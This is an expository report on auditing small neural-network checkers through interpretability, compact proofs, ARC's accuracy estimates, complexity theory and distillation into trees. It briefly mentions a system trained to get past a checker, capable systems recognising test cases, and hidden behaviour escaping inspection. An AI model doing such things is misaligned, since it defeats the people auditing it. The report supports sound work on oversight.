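Wu and colleagues do not treat a bound of 0% as strong evidence against an explanation. The class-based account contains correct observations about individual neurons, and a better proof might have made better use of them. A good bound is strong evidence for an explanation. But as with modular addition, it is evidence about only one network, since the explanation held for little more than half of the 100 networks.

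### Attempts to automate the proof

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means. But people have had to write each proof by hand, for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a procedure that could in principle remove this bottleneck. It starts from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity in many layers of a network into one shared list of features, each meant to have a recognisable meaning.

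The proof follows the error from layer to layer. If the crosscoder's description of one layer is off by at most e, and the next layer can magnify differences by a factor of at most K, then the error there is at most

K × e + the new error added at that layer.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each layer can multiply the error from the previous layer by K = 3 and adds a new error of 0.01. Over five layers, the bound grows from 0.01 to 0.04, 0.13, 0.40 and 1.21, so a description that is nearly right at every layer may guarantee nothing about the output. In the experiments, which used language models that write simple children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single layer of neurons but worthless for a whole model.

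Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron. The largest feature accounted for about 30% of the total feature strength at a typical neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on this mixing raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. A stronger penalty raised it to 80% but increased the error of the crosscoder's description by 20%. These descriptions were easier to reason about but still not accurate enough for a proof about the whole model.

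### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested assuming the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, has made this its main line of research. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but says it has failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

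ARC equates explaining a trained network with estimating its accuracy mechanistically, which means deducing the figure from the weights without generalising from sample runs. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, if a network chooses among ten answers, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy before any analysis. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One way to judge the estimate is to compare it with random testing and see which comes closer to the true accuracy, on average, for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as random testing if it is given suitable advice about the network.

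The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence remains. A fact that had a one in two chance of being true carries one bit of surprise, and a fact with a chance of one in 2ᵏ carries k bits. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the facts checked in the explanation + surprise of the actual accuracy, given the estimate.

ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For example, picking the best of 2⁴⁰ random networks would be 40 bits of optimisation, which can account for 40 bits of coincidence. Any coincidence beyond that still has to be explained.

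### The ten-parameter network in full

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and reports the position of the second largest, which is simply the smaller of the two. It has two neurons, A and B, which it updates after each number. Rescaling the neurons makes their input weights +1 and −1 without changing any verdict. The calculation is then:

After x₀: A = ReLU(x₀) and B = ReLU(−x₀)

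After x₁: A′ = ReLU(x₁ − aA + bB) and B′ = ReLU(−x₁ + cA − dB)

Δ = QB′ − PA′

The network classifies x₁ as the smaller number if Δ is positive and x₀ if Δ is negative. It has two input weights, four weights a to d, and four output weights, which combine into the positive numbers P and Q. In the trained network, a and d lie between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1.

If a, b, c and d all equaled 1, A′ would be ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B′ would be ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Only the neuron for the larger number would be on, and the network would always answer correctly. ARC built this version by hand. The trained network only approximates it, and the table shows what happens when x₀ is positive.

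| Position of x₁ | Neurons on | Δ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| below ax₀ | B′ | Q(cx₀ − x₁) | x₁ is smaller: always correct |
| between ax₀ and cx₀ | both | (aP + cQ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ | depends on the exact weights |
| above cx₀ | A′ | −P(x₁ − ax₀) | x₀ is smaller: always correct |

Negative values of x₀ give three more regions of the same kind, so the network has six linear regions. In four of them, the signs and rough sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. Errors can occur only in the other two, which surround the line x₀ = x₁.

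In each of these two regions, Δ has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, and the verdict changes where x₁ = (a₀/a₁)x₀. For a perfect network the ratio would be 1. ARC found that the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, so every direction in the plane of x₀ and x₁ is equally likely, and the error rate is the share of a full circle that lies between the network's dividing line and the correct one. Near a slope of 1, a change of 1/2,048 in the slope turns a line by about half of 1/2,048 radians. The two regions together contribute 1/2,048 radians out of 2π, which gives

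error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas a comparable estimate from testing would need tens of thousands of samples.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- The signs of the ten parameters carry 10 bits, and whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1 carries another 4, making 14.
- Which coefficient is larger in each of the four safe regions carries 4 bits.
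- The near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions carries 11 bits each, or 22.

Almost no surprise remains after the estimate, because the calculation is essentially exact. The bit count is debatable. In the safe regions, the ratio of the coefficients is a, b, c or d, so the 4 bits for comparing them repeat information already in the 14 bits, and a stricter count would give 36 bits.

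The amount of optimisation that training performed is even less certain. ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly matches" it, reasoning that training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The size of the weights in bits sets an upper limit, but for ten weights stored at 32 bits each, that limit would be 320 bits. Although the standard for full understanding is precise in principle, applying it therefore takes judgement, even for a network with ten parameters.

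### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC's analysis of the small network checks every region. This stops working as networks get deeper, because the number of regions can grow exponentially and each check adds surprise. The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input, has four neurons, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in it, so that one check could cover several regions. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as testing. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, although the analysis helped it build a 99.99% accurate version by hand.

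The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for neurons that depend on only a few others and was able to describe five of them.

| Neuron | Approximate value after each new number |
|---|---|
| 2 | the largest number before the latest |
| 4 | how far the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum, if at all |
| 7 | the overall maximum minus the latest number |
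| 6 | the same, but leaving out the number one step before the latest |
| 1 | the same, but leaving out the number two steps before the latest |

All these maximums count zero as a candidate. After the numbers 2, 7 and 5, the value of neuron 7 is 7 − 5 = 2. Neuron 6 excludes the 7, so its value is 5 − 5 = 0. The difference between them shows that 7 was the largest number and that without it the maximum would be 5, the second largest. With a full set of ten such "leave-one-out" maximums, a network could solve the whole task. ARC built such a network by hand with 22 neurons, and it reached 99% accuracy.

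The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot work in quite the same way as the handmade version. ARC described five of them. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and ARC failed to match them with neurons in the handmade version. It also ignored the approximation errors in its five descriptions, which grow as the neurons become more complex. The analysis therefore gives a plausible idea of the network's strategy but no estimate of its accuracy, so it is incomplete by ARC's standard.

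ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as testing does. A single estimate might be right by luck, so ARC suggested adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimates' squared error over many altered networks.

Readers soon made some progress. One described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 as combinations of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This description fitted the neurons' activity with an R² of 0.992 overall, but only about 0.95 in some cases. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the pattern, and had not examined the other ten neurons.

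Another reader studied how the network turns its final activity into a position. The activity moves along a spiral as more numbers arrive, and a smaller offset indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. ARC replied that this was getting close, but the correlations would have to be deduced from the weights, not just observed. The reader then found that the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable after a large number arrives, so the remaining steps can be treated as one linear calculation. Neither reader claimed to have met the challenge, and nobody appears to have published a solution since.

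### Better than sampling on random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a bell-curve distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. They track the neurons' average activity, how pairs of neurons vary together, and a limited number of more complicated relationships. This lets them estimate the network's average output without running it on any inputs.

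On networks with 256 neurons per layer and random weights, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The error shrinks as the layers get wider, and it is not yet known whether any such method can match sampling on narrow networks. So a checker with few parameters, though easier for people to inspect, may be harder to analyse in this way.

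The results for rare events are the most relevant to auditing. The team estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. That many samples would almost always miss an event with a probability of around one in 570,000, but the method estimated such probabilities with a typical error under 30%. In a checker, such an event might be a confident approval of something dangerous.

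Training removes the randomness that makes this possible, because it adjusts the weights to work together. ARC's researchers think they would have to separate the structure produced by training from what still looks random, and that this would probably require a record of the training. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, but for human language only examples are available. ARC has since opened a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but it also concerns random networks. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says the work matters for safety because a capable system may recognise test cases, so running it on many inputs would reveal little about how it acts in unusual situations.

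### What an auditor would need

In some respects, an auditor needs less than full understanding in ARC's sense. For the ten-parameter network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights are enough to prove that every error lies in one of two regions around the line x₀ = x₁. If errors there are harmless, the auditor does not need to know that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048, or why. Gross and colleagues' method can also bound any formally defined score, so an auditor could count only the bad outputs that a checker accepts and ignore the good ones it rejects.

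The standard is too lenient in another respect. The error rate of 1 in 13,000 applies to random inputs. A system trained to get past the checker could choose two nearly equal numbers every time, and the network might then be wrong far more often. Surprise accounting can show that people fully understand the network's average accuracy, but this doesn't protect against such a system. The proof about where the errors lie is more useful for that protection than the exact error rate.

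Both methods also need a formula for the right answer, and nobody has one for harm. An auditor can formally state narrower requirements. For example, the nine-parameter dose checker should never reject a dose but accept a larger one for the same patient. It violates this rule, and an auditor could find that out without deciding what the correct dose is.

### The dispute over complete understanding

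*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* appeared in 2025 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. ARC says it released AlgZoo "in the wake of recent debate about pragmatic versus ambitious visions". The ambitious vision is to reverse-engineer networks completely. Shlegeris's preference for judging methods by practical tasks is close to the pragmatic view.

ARC belongs to the ambitious side but criticises its researchers for putting too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much into partial accounts of enormous ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC regards understanding AlgZoo's small networks as practically a prerequisite for understanding large ones completely. It hopes the collection will either help researchers reach that understanding or show them how far they are from it.

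But ARC's own goal is an algorithm that produces accurate estimates for networks of any size, which is not quite what the word "interpretability" suggests. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as interpretability. An auditor might use such an algorithm to learn how often a checker fails without learning how the checker works. ARC also expects that partial success, such as in estimating rare failures, could be useful in practice, which brings it closer to the pragmatic side than its ambitions imply.

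Much of the disagreement depends on what is left in a network after people have described all they can. Gross and colleagues suspect that the remainder often has no short explanation, which would make even fairly small networks impossible to understand completely in human terms. ARC's conjecture could still be true, because an estimate can treat the remainder as random, while a proof has to allow for the worst case. The conjecture assumes access to the history of how training selected the weights. Outsiders rarely have this for a commercial model, but a developer who trains a checker to be audited could keep the complete record.

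## What theory says about the cost of explaining a network

Nobody has fully explained ARC's 432-parameter network, but a better method might. Complexity theory, which studies how fast the computation a problem needs grows with the problem's size, can rule out some methods before anyone invents them. A problem of size n is tractable if an algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. Checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem takes polynomial time, but every known method for finding one can take exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists.

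These results concern the worst case, so they imply that some networks are hard to analyse, but not that a given checker is one of them. They also describe how the difficulty grows with network size, and a computer may still be able to analyse a network of small fixed size by brute force.

### Proving a property of a ReLU network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within other linear limits, which is what a verifier does when it looks for a counterexample.

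The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron can evaluate a clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃)))

If at least one of the three terms is 1, the ReLU gives zero and y is 1. If all three are 0, y is 0. The network adds up the y values of all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause. A fast method for finding out whether a network's output can reach a given value would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. (A few extra neurons force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.)

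The difficulty arises because each neuron can be either on or off. A simple solver assumes a state for every neuron and solves the linear problem that remains, so a network with n neurons can require solving 2ⁿ linear problems. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced, postpones these choices as long as possible. In the worst case, it may still face exponentially many, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

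The same work shows how far practice can differ from the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. Each has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU neurons, which allow 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. The team checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on one, for 171 checks in all. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. Fixing the state of about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others. Even so, proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing.

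Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned a single property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the network's lowest-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Violating it turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The verifier's results were correct, but the property did not describe the behaviour people wanted.

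It may therefore be possible to prove properties of a checker with a few inputs and 300 neurons. Proving something about the system it checks is harder, because the solver must handle the neurons of both networks at once. Katz and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tried to prove that, for any input, small changes never change the output much. This requires two copies of the network in one formula, and they succeeded only with small networks.

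### How depth multiplies linear regions

A few neurons can produce a large number of linear regions if they sit in successive layers. A short calculation shows how. Take a layer of two neurons that computes

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2).

As x goes from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so its graph is a tent with two straight pieces. If a second layer of the same kind takes T as its input, its output rises and falls once while T rises and again while T falls, so the graph has two tents and four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers with 20 neurons in total produce 1,024. A single layer of 20 neurons could produce at most 21, because each neuron can add at most one bend.

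This growth depends on the weights as well as the depth. Suppose every layer's output is scaled down so that the tent peaks at 0.49 instead of 1. The input to each later layer then never reaches 1/2, so that layer's second neuron never turns on, and the ten-layer network has only two pieces. The six-neuron network of Stargalla and colleagues also used only a fraction of its possible patterns. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a checker's size how many regions it has, and a large theoretical maximum doesn't prove that listing them is impractical.

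### Four questions about one verdict

An auditor may want to know why a checker reached a particular verdict. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer the same four questions for three kinds of model. The models read a list of yes-or-no features and accept or reject:

- A decision diagram is a flowchart that looks at one feature at a time and never looks at the same one twice on the way to a verdict. Decision trees are a special case.
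- A linear model adds up a weight for each feature that is present and compares the total with a threshold.
- A multilayer network has at least one layer of ReLU neurons between its inputs and its output.

Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that uses such a model to reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, such as deleting two formulas. The author could also ask for a sufficient reason, a set of features that guarantees rejection whatever else the paper contains, such as "more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 point". A third kind of explanation is a count, for instance that the model accepts only one in 20 of the possible papers that don't cite the journal.

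| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the verdict? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs does the model accept? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

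Every label except "polynomial" stands for problems with no known fast solution. In a coNP-complete problem, the reverse of an NP-complete one, a single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but there is no known quick way to confirm a yes. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are probably harder. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems probably remain hard even with a machine that solves NP problems instantly. Finding a short sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete because it contains one search inside another: for every candidate set of features, someone must check that no change to the remaining features could change the verdict.

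The first question is easy for linear models because each feature has a fixed effect. The features can be ranked by how strongly each supports a verdict, and if changing the top k doesn't reverse the verdict, no other k changes will. In a multilayer network, one feature's effect can depend on all the others, so no such ranking exists.

Counting is the exception, because exact counting is in the same complexity class for linear models as for multilayer networks, even though people often regard linear models as transparent. An efficient method can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage for linear models, but under standard assumptions no such method exists for multilayer networks. Random testing does not solve this problem, because it may miss a rare verdict entirely.

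Decision diagrams do better than multilayer networks on all four questions, which is a reason to convert a checker into a tree or diagram if the result is a manageable size. But even for a decision tree, finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the worst case and only explanations of single verdicts, and they don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. The questions are also easier to answer when the checker has few features. With 20 yes-or-no features, a computer can answer all four questions by running the checker on each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, which is impossible with 200 features.

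They also compared networks of different depths, counting the minimum-change question as harder for one group of networks than for another if it belongs to a higher level in a finer ranking of hard problems. By this measure, the question is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided that the levels of the ranking really differ, which is unproven. The result holds for networks whose weights have few digits. Shallow networks are still not easy to explain, since all the hardness results in the table hold for a small, fixed number of layers.

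### Finding the neurons responsible

The four questions concern a network's inputs and outputs. Explaining the mechanism also requires finding the circuit, meaning the neurons that produce the network's behavior. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer networks.

Adolfi and colleagues' basic example is the sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the others are removed. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete if it only has to match the network on one known input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on every possible input. Checking a candidate on one input takes a single run, but checking it on all inputs is itself a hard search problem. They think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful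 on a set of examples often fail on other inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation, such as accepting circuits that exceed the smallest possible size by a fixed number of neurons, or using methods that succeed only with high probability. None of them makes the problem tractable. The problem remains hard even when the network's depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights and the size of the circuit are all small. They also showed that finding a short sufficient reason is hard for networks with just one hidden layer.

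That list of small quantities does not include the total number of neurons in the network. The traffic-sign checker of Xie and colleagues has only 15 hidden neurons, so an auditor could test every possible circuit on any given image. With 300 neurons, the number of possible circuits has 91 digits, so an auditor would need to exploit some structure instead of testing them all.

More modest goals are tractable. An auditor can remove neurons one at a time until the verdict changes, then put the last one back. The remaining neurons reproduce the verdict on that input, and removing the restored neuron would change it, though some of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues call the remaining set a quasi-minimal circuit. They suggest that automated tools sometimes give interesting results because the tools find such circuits, which would also explain why the circuits are often larger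 than necessary or wrong on other inputs. An auditor can also easily find neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another. Testing whether a verdict survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group is feasible if the group is small.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could in principle have a structure that makes the hard problems easy, but they say the evidence so far is against it. Much of that evidence is that existing tools produce inconsistent or unfaithful circuits, which could also be because the tools are poor.

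### Dropping an input

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines the seemingly simpler question of whether a particular input matters at all. An auditor might ask this to confirm that a checker ignores who wrote a text. For a compact description such as a circuit of logic gates, confirming that an input never affects the decision is coNP-complete, even when there are only two possible decisions.

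Simas tested the idea on a classifier of handwritten digits built from decision trees. It divides each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 test images, so an auditor who relied on those images would have concluded that the other five were irrelevant. But fifteen blocks are necessary to reproduce the predictions on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in what the eleven-block version leaves out but receive different predictions.

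The classifier's trees divide the possible inputs into boxes, and all the inputs in one box get the same prediction. A block is safe to drop unless two boxes with different predictions overlap on all the remaining blocks, so he could compare pairs of boxes instead of running the classifier 4.3 billion times. The hardness result applies to arbitrary compact descriptions, but this classifier's structure meant that the audit required little computation.

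### More than one explanation that fits

Even unlimited computing power would not always reveal which explanation is correct. Experiments on tiny networks have turned up many incompatible explanations that all fit the same network. An invented network with two neurons shows how this can happen. It reads two digits, x and y, each 0 or 1, and reports whether they differ:

A = ReLU(x + y)

B = ReLU(x + y − 1)

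score = A − 2B, and the network answers "different" if the score is above 1/2.

One explanation is that A counts the ones and B corrects the count when there are two. Another is that A checks whether at least one digit is 1, B checks whether both are, and the network answers "different" if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Under the second explanation, the values 1 and 2 of neuron A are equivalent, so causal scrubbing could swap them. The score would then be 1 or 2 with B at 0, and −1 or 0 with B at 1, so the answer would never change. Both explanations therefore pass causal scrubbing perfectly on all four inputs.

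The choice between the two explanations matters for other inputs. If x and y are both 0.5, the score is 1, and the network answers "different" although the inputs are equal. Someone who thinks the network adds its inputs could predict this mistake, but someone who thinks it performs two logical tests would have no reason to expect it.

The same ambiguity can arise about which inputs matter. Simas gives the example of a system with two inputs that only ever receives (0, 0) or (1, 1) and must respond differently to each. "It relies on the first input" and "it relies on the second" both explain its behaviour completely. He proves that if all combinations of inputs are allowed, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs that determines the response, so the ambiguity disappears. This guarantee doesn't extend to neurons, because two of them can duplicate each other on every possible input.

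Examining parts one at a time can also mislead, even in transformers that match brackets, a task close to that of Redwood's parenthesis checker. Suppose training had given the dose checker from earlier in the report two more neurons, both computing ReLU(2w − d), with one raising the score by five times its value and the other lowering it by the same amount. An auditor who looked only at the first neuron would conclude that the checker gives low doses a higher score, but the two neurons cancel, so the verdicts don't change. A trained network would rarely contain such an exact pair, but partial cancellation is common enough that Gross and colleagues had to allow for it in their proofs.

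In a small network, an auditor can avoid this mistake by examining all the parts together. Having several explanations also doesn't prevent a guarantee over all inputs, because a valid proof holds whichever explanation led to it.

### A network with one hidden phrase

A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street involves several of these difficulties. The firm published a neural network with all its weights and asked people to work out what it did. The network reads a short text and outputs 0 in almost every case. Jane Street describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), an account by another solver, the network has 2,721 layers and accepts texts of up to 55 characters.

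He began at the end. All the weights were whole numbers, which meant that someone had designed the network by hand. The last two layers compared 16 numbers, each from 0 to 255, with 16 stored ones. For a computed number v and a stored number x, the comparison was

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

| Case | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| v is less than x | 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| v equals x | 0 − 0 + 1 | 1 |
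| v is greater than x | (v − x − 1) − 2(v − x) + (v − x + 1) | 0 |

The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all 16 numbers match. Alex knew what the last layers detected, but not which text would produce it.

He translated the network into a set of equations for a solver, which ran without finishing. He then simplified the network by removing neurons that merely copied a value from the layer before, which made up 80% of the neurons in about 1,500 layers. He also merged neurons with identical inputs and removed ReLUs whose input could never be negative. This cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. Next he calculated the largest value each neuron could take and found that many had a very narrow range, such as 0 to 1. He rewrote the problem in logical form with 200,000 variables. After a day, a solver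 had reduced these to 20,000 and could get no further.

Alex reasoned that if the designer had made the puzzle solvable but nobody had solved it, the network probably contained a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical cycles, and many standard hash functions, which turn a text into a fixed-length string of numbers, also work in 32 blocks. Alex ran texts through the network, compared the values in the second-to-last layer with the results of several hash functions, and found that they matched those of MD5.

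Alex could describe the algorithm the network used and read the target hash from its weights, but this gave him no way to calculate the accepted text from the hash, so he had to guess. Jane Street had left hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. His search failed with a list of the 10,000 most common words but succeeded with a longer list. The other solver found the answer immediately by trying phrases from an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, and reports that it was the essay's title, "bitter lesson". If the designers had chosen a long random string, understanding the network would not have helped him find it.

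Random testing would have done no better. MD5 has 2¹²⁸ possible results, so if it spreads texts evenly among them, a random text has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of matching. After any feasible number of tests, the network would look like one that rejects everything.

Close reading exposed a bug the designers had missed. For texts longer than 32 characters, the values inside the network no longer matched MD5. Alex spent two days tracing the difference to the first seven layers, which store the text's length in bits. A length of 384 should be stored as 128 and 1, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network stored it as 384 and 0. When Alex wrote to Jane Street, he learned that the bug was unintentional. The network's final output would have been 0 for nearly all these texts with or without the bug, so only someone looking inside the network was likely to notice it. Saying that the network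 computes MD5 described its mechanism well, but wasn't true for every input.

A trained checker would be harder to simplify than this network. Alex could merge neurons safely because every weight and value was a whole number. Training produces weights that only approximate any pattern, so each simplification would introduce an error, and such errors can grow as they did in the compact proofs. But a trained checker would be easier to inspect in another respect, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a test for one secret phrase by accident. Training reduces errors step by step, and an output that is 0 for almost every text provides no information about which way to adjust the weights. A checker with a few dozen neurons also has far less capacity to represent such a function than a network with 2 million nodes.

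Deliberately hidden behaviour is a more serious problem, because cryptographic results show that some of it can escape every efficient method of inspection. An auditor who trained the checker has less reason to worry about this than one who receives only the finished weights.

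## Distillation experiments: turning a network into rules, trees or programs

An auditor who can't make sense of a checker's weights can try to convert the checker into something easier to read, such as a decision tree, a logic diagram or a short program. Some methods convert it exactly, so anything proved about the converted version also holds for the network, but that version may be far too long to read. Other methods, known as distillation, produce a simpler model that usually gives the same output as the network. This model can be as short as its maker likes, but the auditor then has to find out where it differs from the network. Most of the experiments below date from 2017 to 2024, and they used digits, bits and short strings, not text that someone might judge harmful.

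### Unrolling a ReLU network into a tree

The dose checker, for example, can be converted exactly into a tree. Neuron a is on if the dose d exceeds 2w, and neuron b is on if d exceeds 500. The tree tests these two conditions in turn. Each of its four paths fixes which neurons are on, so the score at the end of the path (the leaf) is given by a single linear formula. One path requires a dose above 500 mg but no more than 2 mg per kilogram, which is possible only for patients over 250 kg. For lighter patients the tree can drop this path, and the other three leaves are the three rows of the earlier table.

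*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed that the same procedure works for any ReLU network. In a deeper network, a neuron reads the outputs of earlier neurons. Once a path through the tree has fixed which of those neurons are on, each output is either zero or a linear function of the original inputs, so the later neuron's condition is also a linear test on those inputs. The tree has one level for each hidden neuron, so n hidden neurons give up to 2ⁿ leaves.

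Aytekin's smallest example is a network with four hidden neurons, trained to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 16 leaves, but many of the tests are redundant. For example, if x is below −1.16, there is no need to test whether it is below 0.32. Removing the redundant tests leaves five cases.

| Input x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 |
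| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The table describes the network's behaviour on every input, including its mistakes. For x between about −0.12 and 0.21, the output is negative, although a square cannot be negative. For x = 10, it is about 32 instead of 100. Aytekin points out that the boundaries are not symmetrical around zero, so the network has not learned that x and −x have the same square.

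Such a table quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. Aytekin calculates that a first layer of 64 neurons would produce 2⁶⁴ branches before any pruning. The type of input matters too. A tree for the traffic-sign checker of Xie and colleagues would have at most 32,768 leaves, which a computer could list, but every test would be a weighted sum of 256 pixels. Written out in full, the 32,767 tests would contain about 8.4 million numbers, while the network contains about 1,350.

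Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, made the exact conversion faster and extended it to more kinds of network, though they report that image tasks can still be too large. They also accept that people may find the trees too complex to understand, because each test combines many inputs. They therefore use the tree to calculate how much each input contributes to an output. SHAP and other popular tools that estimate these contributions without a tree gave different answers. Where the team knew the correct answer, only the tree-based figures were right. They caution that an input's "importance" has several meanings, so such comparisons can favour whichever one the researcher prefers. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, convert ReLU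 networks exactly into a similar branching structure, intended for both verification and explanation.

Aytekin also suggests removing leaves that no training example reaches and, if the application permits, treating any input that falls there as invalid. In another of Aytekin's small examples, a network that separates two groups of points, some leaves contained no training data. A checker could reject inputs that fall in such leaves. If the dose checker's training data included no dose above 500 mg, the leaf for those doses would be empty, and rejecting everything in it would remove the fault that lets 700 mg through. The pruned tree would differ from the network only by rejecting more inputs.

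### Compiling a binary network into a decision diagram

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, studied networks in which every input and every neuron's output is 0 or 1. Each neuron is then a rule of logic. One of their examples outputs 1 if

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold, but if C is 1, both are necessary. The team turns each neuron into a small logic circuit of this kind and connects the circuits the way the neurons are connected. A program then compiles the result into a decision diagram, a circuit in which parts joined by "and" never share an input and alternatives joined by "or" are never true together.

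These restrictions make counting easy, because a computer can multiply the counts at every "and" and add them at every "or". In the example, the neuron outputs 1 for three of the four settings of A and B when C = 0, and for one of them when C = 1, which gives 3 + 1 = 4 of the eight possible inputs. The same method works for a network with 256 inputs, where nobody could try all 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

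The team trained networks to tell apart two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, then compiled them exactly.

| Network | Test accuracy | Nodes in the diagram | Links between nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 |
| 1 or 2, Net 1 | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 |
| 1 or 2, Net 2 | 96.93% | 203 | 440 |

Even the smallest diagram would be hard for a person to read. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) used ordinary decision trees and limited them to ten levels because deeper trees are extremely hard for people to understand. Even a ten-level tree can have 1,024 leaves. Decision diagrams are useful because a computer can use them to quickly answer questions about all possible inputs. For instance, Shi and colleagues calculated that, on average over all possible images, 11.77 pixels must change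 to reverse Net 1's classification but only 3.62 to reverse Net 2's, although the networks' accuracies differ by little more than one percentage point.

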